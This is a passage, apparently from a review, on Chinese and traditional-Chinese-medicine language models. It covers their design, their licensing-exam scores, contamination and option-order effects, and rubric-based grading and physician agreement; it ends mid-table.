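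A developer can also leave the model's parameters unchanged and give it instructions and reference books. Xie, Yu and colleagues (2025) did this with ChatGPT to build *BenCao*, which is a different system from the 2023 model BenTsao. They attached more than 1,000 classical and modern texts and wrote instructions on which to consult. For example, the model consults the *Huangdi Neijing*, an ancient classic, for questions about basic theory and an atlas of tongue diagnosis for questions about the tongue.

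The instructions also divide the reasoning into four stages: recognising the symptoms, naming the syndrome, choosing a treatment principle and giving lifestyle advice. At each stage, BenCao checks whether it has enough information, for example to tell whether the condition is cold or heat. If not, it asks a few questions, such as whether the patient often has cold hands and feet. It stops asking when it has covered more than 80% of the core diagnostic points, when two rounds of questions have added less than 10% of new information, or when the user declines to answer. ChatGPT presumably estimates these percentages itself, so they are less exact than they look.

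BenCao's developers revised its instructions based on three licensed TCM physicians' criticism of its answers. Revising instructions is much cheaper than training, and a developer can correct a rule in minutes. However, BenCao depends on a model that OpenAI controls and may change. Its instructions also forbid prescribing, so it gives no formula or dose.

### A knowledge graph joined to a model

Dajing combines a language model with a knowledge graph. The graph might link poor appetite and loose stools to a syndrome, and that syndrome to a formula. Li Wenyou told 杨 that the language model provides broad public medical knowledge, while the graph can represent an individual veteran physician's experience and makes the result easier to explain.

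The system takes a history, names the syndrome, proposes a prescription and then checks it. If a patient reports a cough, the system asks whether the throat itches, whether there is phlegm and what colour it is. Dajing hasn't explained in detail how the two parts work together. *TCM-Eval* (Cheng, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes another system, TCM-KLLaMA, in which a program finds relevant facts in the graph and adds them to the language model's input.

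A graph lets a physician inspect the link behind a recommendation and correct it if it is wrong. But somebody has to build and maintain those links, and a symptom recorded under an unfamiliar name may not match any of them. Li Wenyou says more than 60 leading TCM hospitals use the system, which shows demand for it but not that its prescriptions are right.

### Reasoning chains that end in the right answer

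Textbooks and examination papers often give an answer without the reasoning behind it. Cheng and colleagues developed Self-Iterative Chain-of-Thought Enhancement (SI-CoTE) to supply the missing reasoning. They started with 384,807 questions and answers. Some came from mock examinations, and DeepSeek-V3 wrote the others from passages in 18 official textbooks.

The method divides the questions into batches. For the first batch, DeepSeek-R1 writes out its reasoning and an answer to each question. A program keeps the reasoning only if the answer matches the known one. If the model still fails after several attempts, medical experts write the reasoning themselves. The team then fine-tunes DeepSeek-R1 on the collected reasoning and uses the improved model on the next batch. In symbols, after batch *k*:

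training set *k* = accepted and expert-written reasoning from batches 1 to *k*

model *k* = original DeepSeek-R1 fine-tuned on training set *k*

Each round starts again from the original model, so small changes from repeated fine-tuning don't accumulate. The final model is called ZhiMingTang-M1.

As with Baichuan's filter, some poor reasoning will pass because its answer is right. A model that guesses blindly on a five-option question has a 59% chance, or 1 − (4/5)⁴, of being right at least once in four attempts. The real share of lucky answers must be far lower, because DeepSeek-R1 already answered most examination questions correctly. But lucky answers are most likely on the hard questions, where good reasoning would be most valuable.

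One of the paper's examples is a question about which test most commonly confirms epidemic meningitis. DeepSeek-R1 chose a culture of the spinal fluid, which doctors generally regard as the reference standard, but Cheng and colleagues count this as an error. ZhiMingTang-M1 chose a stained smear from spots on the skin, which matched the examination's answer key. The paper presents this as a gain in TCM knowledge, but the question is about Western medicine, so the example is better evidence that training taught the model what examiners expect.

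### Reading the tongue and the pulse

ShizhenGPT, from the university that produced HuatuoGPT, can receive some of the signs directly. For example, an image encoder turns small patches of a tongue photograph into lists of numbers. An adapter then converts these lists into the form the language model uses for words, so the model can process the photograph and the patient's description together.

ShizhenGPT's training pictures came from TCM books and from articles on the messaging app WeChat. General models wrote many of the captions, and GPT-4o wrote about 65,000 training examples from the pictures and the text around them, so much of what ShizhenGPT learned about tongues is another model's interpretation. In 2025, the larger version of ShizhenGPT scored 66.5% on multiple-choice questions from tongue atlases, against 62.8% for the best general model. Atlases tend to show clear examples in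 good light, so a patient's phone photograph would probably be harder to interpret.

A sensor on the wrist records the pulse as a wave. The system converts the wave into a spectrogram, a chart of how strong each frequency is over time, and passes this to an encoder that OpenAI originally trained to recognise speech. The language model receives the encoder's output in steps that each cover 40 milliseconds, so one heartbeat at 75 beats a minute takes up 20 steps.

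Chen and colleagues tested the 7-billion-parameter version on two pulse tasks:

| Task | ShizhenGPT-7B | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting pregnancy | 80.5% | 50.0% |
| Identifying a disease | 20.6% | 11.1% |

They take results like these as support for the diagnostic value of TCM's traditional methods. The pregnancy result shows that the wave contains useful information, but pregnancy raises the heart rate and changes the circulation, so a program could detect it without any TCM theory. In the disease task, the model was wrong about four times in five. Neither task required the model to recognise a TCM pulse type, such as a weak or slippery pulse, or to use the pulse to choose a syndrome.

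Other developers keep this work outside the language model. BenCao sends tongue photographs to a separate classification program, and Dajing supplies its own tongue camera and pulse sensor.

### One patient, from signs to dose

The tired patient in the textbook case, who has a poor appetite and loose stools, could also have chronic gastritis. *Digitally Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Traditional Chinese Medicine* (2026) gives this disease as an example of one that may appear as stagnation of liver *qi*, deficiency of the spleen, or deficiency of stomach *yin* (roughly, a lack of moisture). Each needs a different treatment.

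ShizhenGPT could examine the tongue from a photograph and the pulse from a sensor. Any of the systems then has to recognise the complaint about food, whatever term the physician used for it. BianCang would diagnose deficiency of spleen *qi* using patterns from its tens of thousands of patient records. Dajing's system could also follow links in its graph, and BenCao would probably ask more questions first.

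The treatment principle, strengthening the spleen and replenishing *qi*, is standard textbook knowledge that any of these routes can supply. BenCao would then suggest changes to diet and rest rather than a formula. Lingdan was trained on spleen and stomach prescriptions, and ZhiMingTang-M1's training data includes about 15,000 items on herbal formulas, so either might suggest the Four Gentlemen Decoction.

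The dose is harder because even official sources differ. The textbook decoction contains 9 grams of poria, but the pharmacopoeia's usual range for that herb is 10 to 15 grams. Training data that includes both sources therefore supports either amount. If the patient is also bloated, a physician might add dried tangerine peel, and developers hope to capture this kind of adjustment from case records.

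### Textbook consensus or the habits of a master

Developers disagree about what a TCM model should copy, though this shows more in the data they choose than in open argument. Cheng and colleagues treat the licensing examination and its 18 textbooks as the standard, and they removed questions with more than one plausible answer from their test. This standard is consistent and easy to check, and a model that follows it gives students and patients in different provinces the same advice.

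Li Wenyou takes the opposite view, telling 杨 that the core of TCM AI is to reproduce how veteran physicians think. The case for this is that physicians adapt treatment to the patient, and textbooks can't list every adaptation. According to *LingLanMedBench*, one set of signs may fit several legitimate syndromes or treatments. A test that excludes every question with more than one good answer therefore leaves out part of ordinary TCM practice.

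But a model that copies famous physicians may also copy their mistakes, and published cases probably favour successes. Famous physicians also disagree with each other, so a model trained on hundreds of them may produce a blend that none of them would prescribe. A graph of one physician's methods avoids the blending but reproduces that physician's errors more faithfully.

*DFGLM-TCM* (2026) describes a compromise that uses separate models for the two kinds of knowledge. One retrieves information and answers factual questions, while another learns from structured clinical data to reason about cases and suggest prescriptions. This seems sensible, since the answer to a question about a herb's maximum dose should not depend on one physician's preferences. The developer must still decide whose experience the second model should learn from.

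Both sides measure success by agreement with TCM authorities, and the evidence that TCM treatments work is contested. Many trials of herbal formulas have been small or poorly controlled, and systematic reviews often find too little good evidence to reach a conclusion. Yip, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models in Integrative Medicine*, note that diagnostic criteria are not standardised across TCM and modern medicine, which also makes it harder to decide which patients belong in a trial.

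A large randomised trial published in 2023 found that heart attack patients given Tongxinluo, a compound TCM medicine, had fewer serious cardiovascular events than those given a placebo. But everyone in the treatment group received the same product, so the trial is evidence for that product, not for choosing herbs by syndrome. A model could match an expert's syndrome diagnosis, formula and doses exactly and still recommend a treatment that doesn't help the patient.

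## What do medical examination scores show?

Researchers first tested medical models on examinations because past exam papers were public, had agreed answers and had a pass mark set for human candidates. In *CMB*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2023) preferred exam questions to those from hospitals and websites, which raised problems of privacy and accuracy.

The written part of China's national medical licensing examination has 600 multiple-choice questions, and candidates must answer 360 correctly to pass. According to *Guiding Clinical Reasoning with Large Language Models via Knowledge Seeds* (2024), candidates must already have five years of medical education and at least one year of assessed clinical practice. They also take a practical test with simulated patients. Models take only the written part, so a model that passes has met only one of the requirements for a newly licensed doctor.

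### Three benchmarks from 2023

*Benchmarking Large Language Models on CMExam* (2023) introduced a collection of past licensing exam questions from the internet. Its developers gathered 96,161, removed duplicates and questions that needed an image or table, and kept 68,119. GPT-4 answered 61.6% of the test questions correctly, while the people whose results came with the questions averaged 71.6%. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 74.6% on the questions people found easiest to 27.2% on the hardest. In *TCMQA*, by contrast, the best model did well on questions that all three practitioners got wrong.

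CMB is larger, with 280,839 questions from examinations for nurses, pharmacists and technicians as well as doctors. It also includes 74 written cases from medical textbooks, with 208 questions about diagnosis and treatment.

*MedBench* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2023) follows the stages of a doctor's career. Its first version had 40,041 questions: 27,248 from the licensing examination, 2,841 from the examination for residents, 8,927 from the examination for promotion to doctor in charge, and 1,025 based on real patient records. On the licensing questions, GPT-4 scored 64.9%. Huatuo, a specialised model later renamed BenTsao, scored 22.3%, barely above the 20% expected from guessing among five options.

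One MedBench question describes a 35-year-old herdsman whose fever has risen and fallen in waves for a week. His white cell count is 6.0 × 10⁹ per litre, with a few atypical lymphocytes, and a test called SAT is strongly positive. The options are typhoid fever, sepsis, malaria, brucellosis and Hodgkin's disease.

The answer is brucellosis, an infection that people catch from livestock. The man's work exposes him to it, a wave-like fever is typical, and the normal white cell count makes sepsis less likely. SAT, the serum agglutination test, detects antibodies to the bacterium that causes brucellosis. A candidate who has memorised what SAT is for can answer the question without using the other details.

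ChatGLM, a general-purpose Chinese model, chose typhoid. Its explanation was that typhoid is common among herdsmen and people with good hygiene, and it left out the SAT result. Cai and colleagues found that models could generally justify their correct answers, but their explanations of wrong answers were often illogical.

### Scores on the licensing examination

An October 2026 review by Zong and colleagues collected 51 results from 14 studies, found in a June 2025 search. GPT-3.5 failed in all 24 of its results that reported a pass or fail, and GPT-4 passed in nine out of ten. The highest scores came from March 2025 tests on the 2024 exam, where GPT-4o got 552 of the 600 questions right (92.0%) and DeepSeek-R1 got 523 (87.2%). Both models now have successors. Because GPT-4o missed only 48 questions, the exam leaves little room to tell better models apart.

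Diao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Multiple Large Language Models' Performance on the Chinese Medical Licensing Examination*, gave six models the papers from 2018 to 2024. They identified the Chinese models by product name, without version numbers:

| Model | Average score out of 600 |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 454.8 |
| ERNIE Bot (Baidu) | 442.3 |
| GPT-4 | 435.3 |
| Tongyi Qianwen (Alibaba) | 426.5 |
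| Doubao (ByteDance) | 413.7 |
| GPT-3.5 | 373.3 |

Human candidates averaged 425 in 2018 and 452 in 2024, and the top tenth scored above 510, which no model reached. Diao and colleagues report that DeepSeek scored slightly higher than the average candidate, but their figures are not fully consistent. DeepSeek's average accuracies on the four equally long units give an overall accuracy of 73.3%, or about 440 points, which is between the two human averages. They also give GPT-4's average accuracy as both 72.6% and 77.0%, and count GPT-3.5's 351 points in 2020 as a pass.

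The same model can score very differently on the same exam paper. Three teams gave GPT-3.5 the complete 2022 paper. Two, both covered in the review by Zong and colleagues, reported scores of 36.5% and 54%, while Diao and colleagues reported 66.7%. OpenAI revised the model over time, and the teams worded their instructions differently, but nobody has established how much each of these affected the scores.

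The choice of questions probably affects scores too. On the 2022 examination, GPT-4 scored between 69% and 78% when researchers used at least 494 questions. It scored 81% on a random sample of 160 questions and 84% on 100 hand-picked questions.

A model's country of origin doesn't determine how it ranks. *Performance of Large Language Models in the Non-English Context* reports that Baichuan outscored ChatGPT on the licensing examination, and attributes this to Baichuan having had more training on Chinese medical text. But GPT-4o outscored DeepSeek-R1 on the 2024 examination.

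### Questions the model may have seen

Models may have been trained on public exam papers, and Zong and colleagues could not rule out this contamination for the results they reviewed. Wang and colleagues suspected it when Yi-6B, a small general model, scored 65.9% on CMB's examination questions, higher than GPT-4's 59.5%.

Developers also train openly on examination questions. CMExam and CMB both come with training sets, and CMB's has 269,359 questions. Fine-tuning on CMExam's training set raised ChatGLM's score on the test questions from 26.3% to 45.3%. The test questions were not in the training set, but both sets came from the same examination, so some of the improvement may be better examination technique.

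Wang and colleagues trained Fudan's DISC-MedLLM on examination questions, then tested it on both an examination and written cases. Its examination score rose from 39.8% to 40.9%, but its rating on the cases fell from 3.58 to 3.04 out of 5. This is only one model, but the result suggests that training on examination questions can make a model worse at other medical work.

Researchers can look for memorised items by giving a model the beginning of one and asking it to continue. *BRIDGE* (2025), a benchmark of clinical text, asked each model for the next five tokens five times and flagged an item if at least three attempts matched the original exactly. It found little sign of contamination in most datasets, but more in some that developers had used for training. *MedFact* (2025), a Chinese fact-checking benchmark, gave models the first half of each text and found almost no overlap between their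 continuations and the real ones. Neither check would catch a model that had learned an answer from a paraphrase, and examination guides contain many paraphrases.

A model that had memorised old exam papers should also do worse on new ones. Diao and colleagues saw no large decline between the 2018 and 2024 papers and concluded that memorisation was unlikely. However, human scores rose over those years, so the papers may have become easier, which could have hidden a decline. GPT-4 scored 16 points above the average candidate in 2018 and 20 points below in 2024. This change may be due to chance, since GPT-4 was still 18 points above in 2022, but the results are only weak evidence against memorisation.

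To make memorisation harder, the next version of the benchmark, described in *MedBench* (2024), keeps the answers physically separate from the questions and varies the test.

### The order of the options

A model can also choose a letter for reasons unrelated to medicine. Cai and colleagues found that Baichuan-13B, a general model, strongly favoured option F on questions that only had options A to E. It mostly chose valid options when they had it reason step by step.

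Shuffling the options exposes this kind of behaviour. Suppose a question has five options and the tester asks it five times, moving the right answer from A through to E. A model that always chooses C is right once in five, so it scores 20% if each version counts separately. If it must be right every time to get the mark, it scores zero. A model that guesses at random has a one in five chance each time, and its chance of being right all five times is

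(1/5)⁵ = 1/3,125, or about 0.03%

A model that can answer 70 of 100 questions without guessing, and guesses the rest, would score 76 on average on an ordinary test because six of its guesses would be right by chance. Under the stricter rule, its average score would be almost exactly 70, the number it can answer without guessing.

The rule also heavily penalizes occasional errors on questions a model can usually answer. If a model answers each version correctly 95% of the time, and its errors are independent, it gets all five right only 77% of the time. Human candidates see each question once, so the human pass mark doesn't apply to a score under this rule.

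*Performance Gaps and Optimization Strategies in Chinese Medical Large Language Models*, a 2026 study by Jiang, Chen and colleagues in JMIR AI, measured how shuffling the answer options affected ten of the top-ranked models on MedBench, including GPT-4. The study analysed tests from June to December 2024 and defined robustness as a model's ability to give the same answer whatever the order of the options. Robustness was 0.94 for medical knowledge questions but 0.79 for safety and ethics questions. Taken at face value, the lower score means that shuffling changed the answer to about a fifth of the safety and ethics questions.

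It is unclear how Jiang and colleagues calculated these figures. They write that an answer counted only if it was right in all ten orderings, but their 2025 preprint, *Benchmarking Chinese Medical LLMs*, gives the number of orderings as five. Under either version of this rule, robustness could not exceed average accuracy on the same questions, yet the reported robustness was 0.94 and the accuracy on knowledge questions was 0.86. The robustness figure therefore probably includes answers that were consistently wrong, or comes from a different set of questions.

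### Cases with nothing left to find out

The question about the herdsman already includes his occupation and the one test result that matters. A patient at a clinic would probably mention a fever and tiredness. The doctor would then have to ask about animals, think of brucellosis and order the test, none of which the model has to do to answer the examination question.

Benchmark developers often remove unclear or incomplete material. Wang and colleagues started with 108 textbook cases for CMB and kept 74, dropping those that depended on images, lacked enough information to answer the questions, or were too similar to others. Each case has several questions, and the model receives the reference answers to earlier questions before it answers the next. A model that gets the diagnosis wrong is therefore given the right one before it has to suggest a treatment, whereas a real patient would be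 treated for the wrong disease.

Images raise a similar problem. Diao and colleagues had doctors describe each image in words so that all six models could take the same test. The descriptions were not supposed to give away the diagnosis, but the template for chest X-rays ends with the disease that the findings are "consistent with", and its example is pneumonia. Even without that ending, the doctors had already done much of the work of reading an X-ray by finding the abnormality and describing it in medical terms.

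### From knowledge to practice

Gong, Bang and colleagues (2025) reviewed 39 medical benchmarks in *Knowledge-Practice Performance Gap in Clinical Large Language Models*. They report that models now routinely beat people on licensing examinations, but that how this carries over to clinical practice is still poorly understood.

CMB has an early example of a specialised model whose large lead on examination questions disappeared on written cases. HuatuoGPT-II-34B scored 76.8% on the examination, compared with 59.5% for GPT-4. On the cases, which GPT-4 graded, HuatuoGPT-II-34B got 4.60 out of 5 and GPT-4 got 4.67. The general model that HuatuoGPT-II was built from also got 4.67, despite a lower examination score of 69.2%. The differences on the cases are small.

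Across ten models, Jiang and colleagues found that accuracy fell from 0.86 for medical knowledge to 0.80 for safety and ethics, 0.76 for writing medical text, 0.72 for complex reasoning and 0.71 for understanding medical language. Part of the drop may come from the marking, because open-ended answers lose marks for every expected point they leave out, while multiple-choice answers are marked only as right or wrong.

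The study's main contribution is its analysis of 11,909 errors in open-ended answers. Three experts agreed on a class for each type of error:

| Class | What went wrong | Share of errors |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | The answer leaves out an expected point | 39.7% |
| Causal reasoning deficiency | It infers too much or too little from the facts | 17.1% |
| Hallucination | It includes something untrue or absent from the case | 16.1% |
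| Format mismatch | It ignores the required layout | 11.0% |
| Contextual inconsistency, unanswered, output error, deficient medical language | It contradicts itself or is irrelevant, gives no answer, is completely wrong, or uses everyday words in place of clinical terms | 16.2% together |

The types of error varied by task. When models wrote medical text, 64% of the errors were hallucinations. In complex reasoning, 96.3% of the errors (858 of 891) were omissions. The study's abstract calls this figure an "omission rate", which could be mistaken for the share of answers that left something out. The study also gives 891 as the total number of reasoning responses, which can't be right if accuracy was 0.72, so readers can't calculate how often the models made these errors.

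Some omissions were minor. When asked for the signs of intestinal tuberculosis, the model described pain, bowel changes, an abdominal mass, fever and night sweats but left out anaemia. A missing diagnosis would also count as an omission, so the share of omissions doesn't measure the danger to patients.

In a more worrying example, a seven-year-old boy had jaundice, and his CT scan showed a huge, cyst-like widening of the bile duct. The expected diagnosis was congenital dilatation of the duct. The model's answer included the scan finding but went no further than saying that the duct was blocked and more tests were needed.

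The classes also overlap, as Jiang and colleagues acknowledge. For one question, the model had to define agranulocytosis, a severe shortage of a type of white blood cell. Its answer covered causes and treatment at length but did not include the number that defines the condition. The experts classed this as a hallucination, though it looks more like an omission.

### The case for examinations

Examinations are still worth using, largely because marking them is fast and objective. A short program can mark 600 answers in seconds, and two people with the same answer key will get the same score. Anyone who doubts a published result can rerun the test, which is much harder when the result depends on a panel of doctors.

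Examiners also have well-tested methods for choosing questions. Cai and colleagues used item response theory, a standard method in human testing, to sort 7,335 questions into ten levels of difficulty. This lets testers use fewer questions and match them to a model's ability. The formula for the probability that a model answers a question correctly is

P = c + (1 − c) / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones, and c is the chance of guessing the right answer. With five options, c is about 0.2, so a model whose ability equals the question's difficulty has a 60% chance of answering correctly.

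A low score is also more informative than a high one. In one of the studies that Zong and colleagues reviewed, DISC-MedLLM scored 25.3% on the 2023 licensing paper, not far above the 20% expected from guessing. A model that can't pick the right drug from a list of five is unlikely to name it without the list, so a hospital could reject such a model without paying doctors to test it further.

A model can fail an examination for reasons other than a lack of knowledge, so testers should first check the cause. BianQue-2, a model trained for consultations, scored only 3.9% on CMB's examination questions, far below what guessing would achieve, because it was bad at following the instructions for multiple-choice questions. On the written cases, it scored 3.75 out of 5, higher than DISC-MedLLM.

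## How are open-ended answers graded, and do the graders agree?

Multiple-choice exams can be graded with an answer key, but open-ended answers are harder to grade because two good replies to the same patient may share almost no sentences. Testers can measure how much a reply overlaps with a reference answer, give it one overall mark, or check it against a rubric of yes-or-no criteria. Recent medical benchmarks mostly use rubrics and have a language model judge whether each criterion is met, so the quality of the scores depends on both the criteria and the judge.

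### Overlap and overall marks

The older automatic measures, BLEU and ROUGE, come from research on translation and summaries. They count the words, or short runs of words, that an answer shares with a reference answer. Suppose the reference is "Do not take ibuprofen with warfarin". The answer "Do take ibuprofen with warfarin" could cause serious bleeding, but its word-overlap F1 is 0.91. The correct answer "Avoid ibuprofen while you are on warfarin" scores only 0.31. *LLMEval-Med* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) calls such measures unreliable and criticises earlier benchmarks, including MedBench, for depending on them.

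An overall mark takes an answer's meaning into account. GPT-4, for example, rated answers to CMB's written cases out of 5. But one grader may give a 3 where another gives a 4, and the mark doesn't show what was wrong with the answer.

LLMEval-Med, a benchmark from Fudan University, grades answers against a checklist. For questions of medical knowledge, experts list core and secondary requirements. An answer that meets both gets 5, and one that meets only the core requirements gets 4. A lower score means essential information is wrong or missing, and an answer with an obvious safety risk gets 2 at most. Zhang and colleagues report the share of answers that are usable, meaning they score at least 4. On 677 questions in 2025, DeepSeek-R1 had the highest share (64.2%), followed by OpenAI's o1-preview (61.2%) and Baichuan-M1 (60.3%).

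Reference answers can be wrong too. Ten licensed physicians checked a sample of LLMEval-Med's items and found 86% factually correct, compared with 73% for MedBench in the same check. About one in seven LLMEval-Med items could therefore still lead graders to penalise a right answer or reward a wrong one.

### Thirty criteria for each case

With a rubric, graders make many small decisions instead of giving one overall mark. *ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes one of the largest Chinese rubric-based benchmarks, built at Alibaba. It has 2,500 open-ended cases in 36 specialties, and each case has 30 criteria. A team of 141 physicians wrote and reviewed the cases, and each case took 8 to 16 hours to write.

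In one case, a 62-year-old man with a ten-year history of high blood pressure has chest tightness on exertion, then develops chest pain at night with sweating. An answer earns credit for treating this as an emergency, listing the warning symptoms early, and recommending suitable tests. Other criteria cover asking for missing information, warning about the risks of prescription drugs, and giving follow-up advice. Some criteria, such as those on clear communication, recur across many cases, but about 42% of criteria appear in only one.

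Zheng and colleagues tested 11 models, which required 825,000 grading decisions. GPT-5.1 made each decision from the question, the answer and a single criterion. If a criterion had several parts, the answer had to satisfy all of them.

The simplest score is rubric accuracy, the share of criteria that the answers met. It ranged from 39.6% for Grok 4.1 Fast to 52.1% for GPT-5.2. Earlier models had done poorly on these cases, so the figures don't describe performance on ordinary questions.

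### A score with a threshold

An answer can collect points for politeness and general advice while missing what matters in the case. Zheng and colleagues therefore introduced the Clinician-Anchored Coverage Score (CACS), which gives no credit until an answer meets a minimum number of criteria, *k*. The credit for one case is

credit = max(0, criteria met − *k* + 1) / (30 − *k* + 1)

CACS@*k* is the average credit over all cases, as a percentage. Zheng and colleagues set *k* at 10, so the denominator is 21:

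| Criteria met | Rubric accuracy | Credit under CACS@10 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 30.0% | 0 |
| 10 | 33.3% | 1/21 = 4.8% |
| 20 | 66.7% | 11/21 = 52.4% |
| 30 | 100% | 21/21 = 100% |

The models scored between 17.8% and 32.9% on CACS@10. GPT-5.2 was first, followed by Baichuan-M3 (27.8%) and Claude Opus 4.6 (26.9%).

Every model's CACS@10 was 19 to 22 points below its rubric accuracy. Most of this gap comes from the formula, although Zheng and colleagues present it as their central finding and attribute it to answers that meet isolated criteria without reaching the threshold. GPT-5.2 met 15.63 criteria on average. If it had met exactly that many in every case, and so never fallen below the threshold, its CACS@10 would have been (15.63 − 9)/21, or 31.6%. Its actual score was slightly higher. The two measures also rank the 11 models in the same order, so the threshold adds little when comparing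 models.

The formula can even give an erratic model a higher score than a consistent one. A model that meets 12 criteria in every case has a rubric accuracy of 40% and a CACS@10 of 14.3%. A model that meets 4 criteria in half the cases and 20 in the rest has the same rubric accuracy but a CACS@10 of 26.2%. The second model is arguably more dangerous, because patients can't tell which kind of answer they have received.

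### How the doctors' own answers scored

The threshold of 10 came from doctors' performance. Doctors from top-grade hospitals wrote answers to 285 of the cases, and a separate group of doctors graded them. The answers met an average of 10.19 criteria, which Zheng and colleagues rounded to 10.

The median was 9, so at least half of the doctors' answers would score zero on CACS@10. If the threshold marked the minimum for acceptable care, at least half of these answers would be unacceptable. Zheng and colleagues describe it as a reference point for coverage and don't claim that it marks that minimum. The doctors were also fairly junior, as 80 of the 135 who wrote or graded answers were residents, who are still in specialist training.

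The doctors' rubric accuracy was 34.0%, lower than that of any of the 11 models. Physicians tend to write briefly, and a reply of a few lines can't cover 30 points, so the lower score isn't good evidence that the models are better doctors.

### Clinical quality or explicitness

The rubric gives credit for what an answer states, but good advice may not spell everything out. In one case, a patient with long-standing diabetes had dizziness, chest tightness on exertion and near-fainting. Claude Opus 4.6 recognised the high blood pressure and the warning signs of heart disease, but gave some of its advice only in general terms. Two groups of physicians graded the answer and disagreed on most of the criteria. Many of the disputed criteria required specific instructions, such as telling the patient when to seek emergency care or not to adjust medicines without a doctor, and the physicians differed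 on whether general advice was enough.

Being explicit is part of good care for patients, who may not know which symptoms mean they should call an ambulance. A cardiologist already knows this, and about 60% of the cases in ClinConsensus are written for professionals. Physicians also drew on a general list of 73 criteria when writing the rubrics. Some of these have little to do with diagnosis or treatment, such as explaining health insurance or reminding users not to share identifying information.

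There is good evidence that the scores reflect more than an answer's length. The correlation between length and CACS@10 credit was only 0.06, or 0.21 after allowing for differences between models and cases. The models met 60.2% of the general criteria on communication, disclaimers and safety rules, but only 38.8% of those on the clinical content of the case. In a case of suspected lung inflammation caused by cancer immunotherapy, all 11 models left out the same specialist tests and treatment steps, which clearer wording would not have fixed.

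Rubric accuracy is therefore a better measure of completeness than of judgement, which includes knowing what to leave out. Baichuan's use of rubric scores in training may also have helped M3 reach second place.

### Weighting dangerous mistakes

ClinConsensus counts every criterion equally, so in the chest pain case, recognising the emergency earns the same credit as giving follow-up advice. It also has no separate penalty for unsafe advice. An answer could meet 20 criteria, recommend a dangerous dose that none of the criteria covers, and still score 52.4%. Zheng and colleagues leave weights and penalties for future work.

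*A novel evaluation benchmark for medical LLMs illuminating safety and effectiveness* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark that does use weights, the Clinical Safety-Effectiveness Dual-Track Benchmark (CSEDB). Its 2,069 questions come from 26 departments, and each tests one of 30 metrics, 17 for safety and 13 for effectiveness. Seven senior clinicians agreed on the weights over three rounds of voting. Missing a life-threatening symptom or a lethal drug interaction has a weight of 5, miscalculating a dose 4, and misreading a test report 1.

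Some questions are all or nothing, while others give partial credit. If an answer has to satisfy rules worth 5, 4 and 3 points and satisfies only the first, it scores 5/12, or 0.42. The total is a weighted average:

total score = sum of (weight × score) / sum of weights

A model that misses a lethal drug interaction but reads a test report correctly scores (5 × 0 + 1 × 1)/6, or 0.17. Without weights it would score 0.5.

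Wang and colleagues tested six models in May and June 2025. The average was 54.7% for safety and 62.3% for effectiveness, and scores were 13.3% lower in high-risk scenarios than in ordinary ones. The preprint, *A Novel Evaluation Benchmark for Medical LLMs* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2025), includes each model's score on every metric. Three of them show how widely the models differed:

| Model | Lethal drug interactions | Severe allergies | Diagnosing common diseases |
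|---|---|---|---|
| MedGPT | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| OpenAI o3 | 0.67 | 0.48 | 0.76 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.86 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.55 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.62 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.10 |

MedGPT is a specialised model from the Beijing company Medlinker, which employs the study's first author and several co-authors. MedGPT may have won fairly, but because Medlinker helped to design the test, the result needs confirmation from outsiders. Claude scored so low, even on common diseases, that the cause may be something in the set-up rather than a lack of medical knowledge.

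An average can also hide an occasional terrible answer. Wang and colleagues had each model answer 60 questions ten times and looked at the worst of the ten scores. DeepSeek-R1 scored about 0.4 on this measure, down from between 0.6 and 0.8 when they considered only one to three answers. MedGPT's score fell by about a third.

When a model has to write a longer medical text, LLMEval-Med has physicians mark it 0 or 1 for safety, and a 0 makes the text unusable however good the rest is. This is easier to defend than weighting safety within an overall score, because helpful remarks cannot make up for a lethal dose. But a text can be safe because it contains little of use. DISC-MedLLM had a perfect average safety mark, although only 2.1% of its texts were usable.

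### How often physicians agree

A model judge can only be as accurate as the standard it has to match, and physicians often disagree about whether an answer meets a criterion. The percentage of decisions two graders agree on can also be misleading. If one physician marks 90 of 100 criteria as met, and a colleague marks all 100 as met without reading the answers, they still agree on 90% of the criteria.

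Macro-F1 corrects for this by calculating F1 separately for "met" and "not met", then averaging the two. In the example, F1 is 0.95 for "met" and 0 for "not met", so macro-F1 is only 0.47.

Zheng and colleagues had two groups of physicians grade the 11 models' answers to 250 cases, which gave 82,500 decisions per group. One group was mostly residents and the other mostly attending physicians, who have finished residency. Agreement between the groups, measured by macro-F1, averaged 0.772 and ranged from 0.706 on Kimi K2.5's answers to 0.837 on DeepSeek V3.2's. Both groups marked roughly half the criteria as met, so these values mean that they disagreed on roughly a sixth to nearly a third of the decisions, depending on the model. Agreement on Claude Opus 4.6's answers was near the bottom of the range at 0.715, so its score is less certain than DeepSeek's.

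CSEDB's check was smaller. Four cancer specialists graded answers against 411 criteria, and their average macro-F1 was 0.625, where random guessing would give 0.5. Wang and colleagues also report kappa, which measures how far agreement exceeds chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

The physicians' kappa was 0.45, which researchers usually call moderate agreement. If they would have agreed half the time by chance, this means they agreed about 73% of the time. The check covered only one of the 26 departments. In most of the others, a single specialist set the standard for the answers, so there was no way to tell whether a colleague would have set a different one.

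Little of the disagreement between graders in HealthBench seems to come from unusually harsh or lenient doctors. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians, who were split on 22.5% of the items. Differences between physicians explained only 2.4% of the variation in the judgements, and differences between grading criteria explained 15.8%. The remaining 81.8% depended on the particular case and answer. Physicians mostly agreed about clearly good and clearly bad answers, and disagreed about borderline ones.

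Some of this disagreement is avoidable. The odds of disagreement were about two and a half times as high when a question lacked context or was ambiguously worded, though these two problems explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. Real medical uncertainty made no difference. Benchmark developers could therefore improve agreement a little by writing fuller cases.

### How model judges compare with physicians

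Zheng and colleagues compared three judges with both groups of physicians. Besides GPT-5.1, they tried Qwen3-8B, a small general model from Alibaba, before and after fine-tuning it on physicians' decisions:

| Judge | Macro-F1 with the mostly resident group | Macro-F1 with the mostly attending group |
|---|---|---|
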